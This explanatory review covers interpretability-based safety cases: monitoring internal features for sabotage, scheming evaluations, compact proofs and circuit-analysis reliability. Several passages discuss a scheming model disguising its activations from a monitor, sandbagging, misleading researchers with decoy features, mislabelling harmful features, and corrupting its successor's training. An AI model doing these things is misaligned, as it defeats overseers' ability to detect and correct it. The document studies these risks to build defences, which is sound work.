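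The features must be causally relevant to harmful plans. Otherwise, the monitor might be tracking a by-product of those plans, such as the vocabulary models usually use to express them, and a saboteur could plan harm without producing it. The imagined result is stronger than the usual demonstration that a component can cause a behaviour, because it would show that these organisms could not misbehave without the features. But it would show this only for the organisms and inputs in the experiment. One critic warned that researchers who know what the organisms do wrong could settle on a set of features whose removal stops the misbehaviour in that setting but has little effect elsewhere.

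Another experiment tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Researchers would steer features related to truth to make the model confident first that it is being tested, then that it is deployed and unmonitored. If it behaves the same way in both conditions, its good behaviour does not depend on being watched.

This assumes that researchers can change one belief and leave the rest alone, the kind of edit that Joshi and colleagues said requires the factors to be separated. A critic of the sketch doubted that a "truth" feature would separate what the model believes from what it thinks other people believe, and that activating such a feature on the sentence "I am not being monitored" would convince a model of anything so complicated. A failure would be hard to notice, because if the steering changes nothing, the model holds the same belief in both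 conditions and behaves identically, which is the result the developer would report as reassuring.

### A model that hides from its monitor

The sketch also depends on the model not manipulating its own activations. The developer would promise never to use the monitored features in training, because training against a monitor rewards a model both for giving up harmful plans and for representing them in a form the monitor cannot read. Critics replied that this promise is hard to keep completely. If researchers see an alarm, change the training data and retrain until the alarms stop, the monitor has influenced the model even though it was never part of the training signal.

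A model that has never received such a signal would need to work out how to disguise its activations on its own. Grosse thought this was far beyond any plausible capability, but said that a real safety case would have to justify the assumption and that he had no clear picture of how. One reader suggested an experiment using the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic had found in one of its models. Researchers could have the model write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping that feature as inactive as possible, and see whether larger models do better. Success would refute the assumption, but failure would support it only if the model had really tried, which a scheming model has a reason not to do.

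### Model organisms and the miss rate

To validate the whole method, Grosse proposed red-blue games. A red team builds a misaligned model organism that can do harm in some specific context without detection, and a blue team tries to catch it with the planned tests. The games could show how often the monitor misses an attempt, and the value of a silent monitor depends heavily on that number. Let p be the probability, before monitoring, that the model will attempt sabotage, and let m be the miss rate, the probability that the monitor stays silent if it does. Ignoring false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

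P(attempt | silence) = p·m ÷ (p·m + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and the monitor misses one attempt in five, its silence reduces the probability to about 2%. If it misses one in a hundred, its silence reduces the probability to about 0.1%. If the miss rate is unknown, nobody can calculate how much the monitor's silence should reduce the probability.

One respondent to the sketch considered a feature that was necessary for misbehaviour in every case across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and that researchers had found without much tuning on those cases. The respondent would be more than about 80% confident that such a feature would catch a given attempt by an ASL-4 schemer. Together with convincing proof of guilt and a shutdown, that would cut the risk more than fivefold. The respondent thought such a feature was unlikely to exist, and worried about false alarms. The model organisms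 might also deliberately route their misbehaviour through one feature so that researchers learn to trust the wrong monitor.

Proving a low miss rate takes many organisms. If the monitor catches all n of them, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the m for which

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Fourteen organisms without a miss are enough to show a miss rate below 20%. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 organisms, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. The calculation also assumes that the organisms are independent, random examples of the dangerous models a developer might produce, which they aren't, because researchers build the flaws they can think of. Goldowsky-Dill expected that organisms with poisoned training data would be feasible to build but that realistic schemers would be difficult. He noted that a developer could wait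 to catch the first real schemer and study it, but he called this risky.

### What an auditor would have to see

These steps give a list of requirements for a claim of absence that rests on a monitored representation.

| Requirement | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Coverage of routes | Every route to the harm, within the scope of the case, sets off the monitor |
| Coverage of use | The monitor runs wherever the model runs, including inside the company |
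| Transfer | Features learned from staged or borrowed examples still respond when the danger is real |
| Correct label | The feature tracks the model's own intent, as opposed to fiction, typical vocabulary or other people's beliefs |
| Causal relevance | Removing the feature stops the harmful behaviour, and no backup takes over |
| Few false alarms | Mistakes are rare enough for the company to keep enforcing its withdrawal rule |
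| Resistance to hiding | Neither training nor the model itself has moved harmful computation out of the monitor's sight |
| Known miss rate | Tests on enough realistic cases bound the share of missed attempts at the level that the top claim needs |

A claim of presence needs only a correct label, few false alarms and evidence that the feature affects what the model does.

The list omits uniqueness because monitoring does not require it. If two features both fire on every attempt, either can be monitored. A rival explanation is dangerous when it describes a way of making the attempt in which the monitored feature does not fire, and that is already a failure of coverage.

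### Whether such evidence can be highly reliable

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects interpretability to become reliable enough for this role. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he described a future "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power and flaws that jailbreaks exploit. He would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He thought such check-ups would probably be a key part of testing ASL-4 models.

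He first argues that behavioural evidence is weak, comparing the attempt to detect deceit from behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He then points to the speed of recent progress. Within a year, researchers had gone from being unable to identify millions of concepts in a model to finding over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. They could also follow some chains of reasoning, such as the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In an exercise like the red-blue games, several teams found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, some of them using interpretability tools.

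Amodei also acknowledges that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Thirty million features would be at most 3% of them, which is a weak basis for claiming that a concept is absent.

In May 2025, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, published a reply in a personal capacity. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He still found the reasoning appealing, since a deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear and faking its internal computation seems harder. But he thought people were holding behavioural methods to a standard that interpretability does not meet either. The tools for separating a model's overlapping concepts leave errors, so a researcher who finds no mechanism for deception cannot tell whether it is absent or is in the part of the model that the tools missed.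 Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model, or even 99.99%, would be enough.

In the discussion, one reader suggested running only the part of the model that researchers understand. Another replied that existing explanations captured at most roughly 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they addressed. Nanda added that an understanding of 99.9% would probably consist of a long tail of small rules, and that harmless rules might combine into something harmful.

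Nanda and Amodei disagree less about a safety case than their conclusions suggest. Nanda used "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Amodei's target for 2027 is to detect most problems, which a tool could do while missing one in ten. Such a tool would greatly help development but would be too weak to support a strict claim of absence by itself.

Nanda instead proposes combining several methods, including interpretability because its errors differ from those of behavioural methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning or setting traps for it. If their errors are independent, a behavioural monitor that misses 10% of attempts and an internal one that misses 20% together miss 2%. But if the internal monitor also misses every attempt that the behavioural one misses, the combined miss rate stays at 10%. An auditor would therefore need the combined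 miss rate, measured by running both monitors on the same attempts. Nanda was unsure of his pessimism, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs that he could not foresee.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still holds that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. The other factors he names are careful training and the developer's willingness or duty to hold the model back when something looks wrong.

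### Scheming safety cases from 2024 to 2026

Apollo Research relied less on the model's internals to address the same threat. It calls an AI scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) proposed three arguments: that the model is unable to scheme, that it could not cause serious harm by scheming, or that the surrounding controls would prevent the harm even if it tried. Evidence that the model is aligned with its developers could support any of them. In a summary from that year, Apollo Research wrote that if models became able to scheme without leaving readable signs, safety cases would need interpretability techniques good enough to monitor the model's internal reasoning. It judged that no existing technique was robust enough.

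Developers have since tried such arguments on real models. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that, in Anthropic's attempt, the plan to base a case on the three pillars of capability, alignment and control was inadequate for current models.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the question to subversion, meaning that a model tries to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control mechanisms. A developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

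1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. Anyone monitoring the model would detect subversive reasoning.

The claim that no attempt took place depends on the claim about detection, because finding nothing in the logs is good evidence only if the search would have found an attempt. The 2024 sketch relies on the same kind of inference. Apollo Research wants models' reasoning to stay legible so that attempts can be detected. Internal features would become necessary if the written reasoning stopped showing what the model was doing.

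Apollo Research is starting to test these claims from inside a developer. In November, its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI examining the same four areas, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Outsiders used to see mostly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. The model could, for instance, try to corrupt the training of its successor.

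In a companion proposal, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) ask developers to show, among other things, that their monitors cover every internal deployment, would detect a rogue deployment, and can be trusted. The last of these adds a requirement to the list above. Developers often build monitors from their own models, and in the 2024 sketch a language model would label the features. If that model were scheming, it could give a harmful feature a harmless name.

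Anthropic's policy has moved away from the idea behind the sketch. Its first version, in 2023, suggested that ASL-4 might require developers to demonstrate mechanistically that a model was unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" instead of prescribing fixed measures for each safety level. For misaligned models in high-stakes settings, they should argue that their systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Once developers can no longer base that argument on limited capability, the policy calls for some combination of restricted access and code review, tests showing that models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, monitoring, and evidence that models have no propensity to deceive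 or sabotage users. It does not require any of these to draw on the model's internals.

Anthropic says it will carry out systematic alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate interpretability for models that can automate AI research, but it sets no error rate or standard of coverage. The strong argument is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for misaligned models but doesn't guarantee this, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Anthropic itself commits to describing capabilities, monitoring and risk in published reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely".

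For the most capable systems, the policy recommends assuming that AI may have manipulated much of the key evidence. If developers applied that standard to internal features, they would have to check the dictionary, its labels and the model organisms for tampering before relying on the absence of an alarm from a monitor.

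## A small transformer whose accuracy was proved from its mechanism

Critics of Anthropic's sketch doubted that any test could show that its monitor covered every route to harm. A mathematical proof offers the strongest form of completeness because it can guarantee a result for all inputs, whereas a test score covers only the inputs in the test set. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) produced such guarantees for very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked out how the models did a task, then used that account to prove a lower bound on the models' accuracy.

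### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy over all possible inputs was 99.92%.

The attention head gives the four positions weights that add up to 1. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 3.4. Given 10, 52, 7 and 50, the head puts about 92% of its weight on 52 and nearly all the rest on 50. It then copies what it attends to, so 52 gets the highest output score. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output have almost no effect. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

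To turn this account into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that read a model's weights and return a number b. For each program they proved that, for every model with this architecture,

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

They had to prove this only once per program. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof for that model, and the number of arithmetic operations in the run is taken as the proof's length.

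### Proof length against tightness

The simplest program runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. This brute-force proof is the baseline because it gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. It takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. An account of the mechanism helps if it gives a bound close to the exact accuracy with much less computation than brute force.

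One shorter proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average. It checks only "pure" inputs, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For 10, 52, 7, 50, the relevant pure inputs include 10, 52, 10, 50 and 7, 52, 7, 50. Gross and colleagues prove that a model that is correct on all the relevant pure inputs must also be correct on the original. Roughly, a mixture of 10s and 7s can't distort the head's output more than the worse of the two would alone. They call this proof cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

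Still shorter proofs cannot check every combination of three numbers, so they rely more on the account of the model's mechanism. For example, they treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case, or replace the table of attention scores with an approximation in which a number's score depends almost entirely on its size. The researchers tried 100 variants of these "sub-cubic" proofs, which brought the total to 102 strategies.

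| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average over 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick that separates averages from small deviations | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest approximations of attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The bound falls because a proof counts every case that it cannot settle as a mistake.

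The savings in computation grow with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on lists of five, ten or twenty numbers. For twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

The bounds also measure how faithful an account is. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for models whose attention scores were close to the approximation. If the approximation is poor, the proof is still valid but guarantees a lower accuracy.

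### Why the unexplained remainder ruins short proofs

Suppose the part of a model that researchers understand puts the right answer 3 points ahead of its nearest rival. The rest of the model consists of 100 terms that nobody understands, each adding or subtracting 0.1. If all 100 counted against the right answer, they would take away 10 points and leave it 7 points behind. A proof must allow for this. If the signs were unrelated, most of the terms would cancel, their total would typically be about 0.1 × √100 = 1 point, and the model would be wrong about once in a thousand inputs. But nobody has proved that the signs are unrelated. The proof could add up the terms exactly for every input, but that would mean running the model, which a short proof is supposed to avoid.

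The same thing happens in the models that find the largest number. Their table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the remainder left by their approximation changes the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. Moving up by one number raises the score by about 7 in the same units, so the remainder hardly matters. But finding the 1.85 bound requires multiplying out the matrices, which takes a lot of computation. Methods that need less computation bound the matrices separately and assume that their errors combine in the worst way.

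The best of these methods gives a bound of 5.67, which is still less than one step. A faster method gives 97, or about 14 steps, so the proof can no longer rule out that the head gives more attention to 40 than to 50. Switching to the faster method cut the model's proved accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%. Another standard method gives 2,732, or about 390 steps, which guarantees nothing because the numbers span only 63.

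Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up co-written by Gross, bounds the error after each layer by

error after layer n ≤ K × (error after layer n − 1) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error of a single layer. The real errors may largely cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do.

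### What an auditor would gain

An auditor with such a proof would not have to argue that the test inputs resemble those in deployment. The program bounds accuracy separately for each group of inputs, so the auditor can work out a bound for any other mix, including one an attacker chooses.

Average accuracy alone would not be enough. A bound of 95.3% leaves almost 800,000 inputs on which the model might fail, and even a bound of 99.9% would be compatible with path C in the toy example if its trigger appeared once in 10,000 inputs. To rule out a rare trigger, the auditor needs to know which inputs the proof covers.

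The account doesn't have to be unique. If two research groups explain the same model differently and each derives a valid lower bound on its accuracy, the auditor can use the higher one. This matters because training does not always produce the same mechanism. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs of a language model and found that similarly accurate networks used one, two or at least three attention heads for the same task. An auditor who only needs a bound on accuracy can ignore this difference, but it matters if the safety claim is about the mechanism itself.

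The method works for any property that a scoring function can capture. That function is trivial for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formal statement of "does not deceive" to prove. Strategic deception means trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about an outcome, so a scoring function for it would have to account for the model's aims and the other person's beliefs as well as the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unsolved both how to rigorously verify claims about a model's values and whether mechanistic analysis can prove that a dangerous capability is absent.

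The other obstacle is scale. Gross and colleagues proved their bounds for models without MLPs, on a task with an obvious right answer, and even there they could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. They call it an open question whether the approach can work for larger models, and they think this depends mostly on whether interpretability can produce faithful accounts of those models.

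### Larger models since 2024

Researchers have since written compact proofs for small networks that do modular addition and other group operations. In the work on group operations, a more detailed account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. But people had to write each of these proofs by hand.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate this kind of proof for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The method derives the proof from the features of a crosscoder, a feature dictionary that covers many layers at once. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron, and the proof has to allow for their interactions. When the crosscoder was trained with a penalty on such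 overlap, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron retained 63% of the full dictionary's performance in one layer, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also trained the explanation to be easier to verify. They proved limits on how far a sparse autoencoder can depart from GPT-2's real activations when synonyms replace words in the input. This training cut the proved limit by about 90%, but they could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest after such changes. They think this is partly because GPT-2 itself is fragile, since replacing a single word changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time. The guarantee also still depends partly on sampling, because their verifier cannot yet follow the changes through the whole network and they estimate the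 range of activations at each layer from examples.

### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, called provable guarantees for large models "unworkable as a long-term goal" in *Formal verification heuristic explanations and surprise*. It wants to replace proofs with heuristic estimates, which treat unexplained terms as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. In the example with 100 small terms, such an estimate would put the error rate at about one in a thousand, while a proof could guarantee nothing.

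ARC's estimates still differ from ordinary testing because they have to come from the weights. Michael Winer, an ARC researcher, explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that they can never rely on the assumption that a model behaves on unseen inputs much as it does on tested ones. ARC conjectures that for any architecture, some estimate of this kind is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation behind the estimate could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm would use it rather than a person.

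The best evidence so far comes from untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how its average, spread and higher-order statistics change at each layer, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which would suit an auditor worried about path C. The results were weaker in small trained language models, where estimates from the model's internals beat simple sampling but lost to the best black-box methods, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*.

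Treating terms as unrelated is safest in a random network. Training creates structure, and some of it, such as a hidden trigger, makes many small terms line up. Winer accepts that an estimate can then be badly wrong, and ARC hopes to correct it by finding the structure and including it in the calculation. He adds that if someone deliberately disguised the structure in the finished weights, analysing them might be hopeless, so ARC plans to record structure as it appears during training, which an auditor who received only the finished model could not do.

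*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a more specific worry. ARC's method looks for explanations of why a model performs well in training. Scheming may contribute nothing to that performance, so an explanation could account for all of the performance and still omit the scheming. ARC later replied in a comment that it has much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than it had a year earlier. Even a reliable estimate would require a formal definition of the behaviour, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda.

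In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that anyone can give GPT-5.6 randomly generated maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can yet predict that rate by analysing how the model works. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

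## A circuit in GPT-2 and whether two auditors would report the same one

Compact proofs do not yet work for ordinary language models, so researchers judge circuits in those models by experiment. The best-studied example is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. It scores well on several tests, but so do other circuits for the same task. Two auditors who examine the same model could therefore give different accounts of how it works.

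### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences like the earlier example, in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The sentence should end with "Mary", the indirect object. They built test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the margin, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

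A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry it out. Some heads detect that John has occurred before. Others use this signal to make the "name mover" heads attend to Mary instead of John and copy her name to the output. The 26 also include the eight backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed, and two heads that make the right answer less likely.

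To test a circuit, Wang and colleagues switch off every head outside it. They replace each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. Let F(C) be the average margin when only the circuit C works normally, and F(M) the average margin of the full model M. The symbol ∖ means "without", so M∖K is the full model without the set of heads K. A good circuit has to meet three criteria:

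- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

In 2022 the faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full margin, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed the margin by only about 1% of its original value.

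The completeness criterion addresses the problem of paths A and B in the toy example. An account that contains only A matches the full model until someone removes A from both. The account then does nothing, while the model still works through B. Checking every set K of removed heads would take too long, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of similar heads, and found only small gaps between the account and the model. But when they built K one head at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. They could not explain what most of the sets built this way had in common.

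They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the two opposing heads and three others. It was at least as faithful as the full circuit. An auditor who looked only at faithfulness would have had no reason to suspect that half the heads were missing.

The circuit led to a correct prediction about new inputs. If the model picks out the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John, the name already repeated, the model preferred the wrong name in only 0.4% of cases. They concede that someone could have found these inputs without knowing the circuit.

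### How the ablation method changes the score

The 87% figure depends on how Wang and colleagues switched off the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers have to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them, or whole paths
- what values to write in
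- at which token positions to write them
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then varied the ablation method used to test the name circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the circuit's score. Using replacement values from a single other sentence instead of an average lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one.

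The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model has a margin of 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit has a margin of 2 on both. Adding the margins before dividing gives (2 + 2) ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second would have given a substantially higher score. The percentages also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. An auditor worried about rare failures would need to see the worst cases as well as the average.

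No single ablation method is correct, because different methods test the circuit on different tasks. Replacing activations with their average over sentences containing three unrelated names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit must also determine that a name should come next. The 12 neurons in the capital-city experiment behaved differently under the two methods for a similar reason.

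Miller and colleagues confirmed this in tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. In one of them, a connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, but not when its values are replaced with values from other inputs. Three search methods seemed to make mistakes when researchers compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit, but all three were perfect when Miller and colleagues used the circuit that matched the methods' own ablation. A faithfulness score in a safety case therefore means little unless the developer also states the ablation method and the task it implies.

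### Many circuits pass the same tests

Two auditors who agree on the task, the ablation and the metric could still find different circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many accounts pass the same tests, using networks small enough to check them all. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found about 536 consistent readings per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 accounts in total.

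They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that implemented them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, some for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest readings did not narrow them to one either. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer readings, though the decline levelled off after four gates. A network that uses more of its capacity may allow fewer readings, but these results come from toy networks and provide little evidence of how large the effect would be in a language model.

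Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found rival circuits for the name task in GPT-2 itself. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. With everything else set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one of 20 such circuits, only 11 appeared in all 20. The penalty wasn't the main reason for the small overlap, since the circuits from 20 searches without it shared only 20 connections.

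A circuit that can do a task on its own may not work as a backup inside the full model. When Chen and colleagues removed the first of the two circuits and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46%, which is no better than guessing, even though at least 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 connections that the circuits share were essential, or the rest of the model interfered.

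The smallest circuit had three connections and predicted the right name 86.7% of the time by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. An auditor who tested the connections one at a time would have dismissed all three as irrelevant.

Yavuz brought exhaustive checking to pretrained models. The starting point was a demonstration by the company Goodfire, which removed 18 neurons from a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, and changed its answer to the *Lion King* question from Scar to Simba. Yavuz wanted to know how much of such a group is necessary. As described earlier, he selected 12 neurons for each two-step question in three small models and tried all 4,096 subsets. These are the results for the questions on which the full group changed the model's preference:

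| Model | Questions where the full group worked | Questions where separate subsets each worked | Smallest subset that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Twelve randomly chosen neurons never changed the preference. The selected groups had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased the question, but much weaker effects on other questions. So a group can be stable under rephrasing and specific to its question while containing several interchangeable parts. The counts may miss alternatives, because Yavuz looked only within the 12 neurons he had selected. He also identified the separate subsets from the model's scores and did not check what text each would lead the model to produce.

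Two auditors could end up with different circuits even if neither was looking for an alternative. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They resampled the test sentences 100 times and repeated the whole search on GPT-2 small and two Llama models. Small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits, partly because the effect of a single connection varied greatly from one sentence to the next. They want researchers to report this variation routinely. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods hide it because they average over all the examples and can return only one circuit.

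### Turning circuits into regulatory statements

Published research already contains such disagreements. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) revisits the two contradictory, peer-reviewed explanations of how networks solve one algorithmic task. A third paper later found that each was partly right, but that they couldn't be compared directly because they used different methods. Lan and colleagues call for shared auditing guidelines and a public platform where researchers can keep adding replications and criticisms after publication.

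*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often such disagreements would affect a document filed with a regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation that describes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assesses the technical measures that help people interpret the system's outputs (Annex IV). A separate article gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". None of these provisions mentions circuits, but Mahale considers interpretability the obvious source of the evidence they require.

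Developers do not have to file this documentation until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. An amendment in force since July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

Mahale imagined two competent analysts who use the same software to study the name task in GPT-2 small but choose different, defensible settings. There were seven choices to make, and Mahale took every option from a published implementation. The last column of the table shows the share of pairs of analyses that would still disagree if everyone made the same choice in that row. With no choices fixed, 73.2% of pairs disagreed.

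| Choice | Options | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective used in the search | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted input | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Two of the ablation methods do not use corrupted inputs, so the second and fifth rows give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations rather than 28. Multiplying these by the other options gives 18,480 planned analyses, which Mahale calls specifications. A fault in the software library crashed every analysis that used one of the seven search objectives, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the acceptance threshold. The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit.

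A fixed program, published in advance, turned each circuit into a statement for the documentation. The main version gives the part of the network where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements. Mahale did not use a language model to write them, because variation in its output would have been mixed with variation between the circuits.

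The flip rate is the probability that two analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements. If N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that lead to statement c, then

flip rate = 1 − (sum of n_c × (n_c − 1) over all statements) ÷ (N × (N − 1))

For example, if six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late layers, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12) ÷ 90, or about 53%.

Mahale's filing rule uses a simpler number, the share of analyses that support the commonest statement. A developer may file that statement at tolerance α if

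share of the commonest statement ≥ 1 − α

At a tolerance of 5%, the share must be at least 95%. Mahale also considered tolerances of 10% and 20%. In the example with ten analyses, the share is 60%, so the developer could not file the statement at any of the three tolerances.

### How often the statements disagreed

The flip rate was 73.2%, far above the 20% that Mahale had set in advance as the mark of serious instability. The maximum possible with nine statements is about 89%. The most common statement, that the behaviour lies in a distributed circuit in the early layers, had a share of 41.1%, about half of what even the loosest tolerance requires. The second most common, that it lies in a sparse circuit in the late layers, had 28.5%. These statements contradict each other, so an auditor could not treat them as two wordings of one finding.

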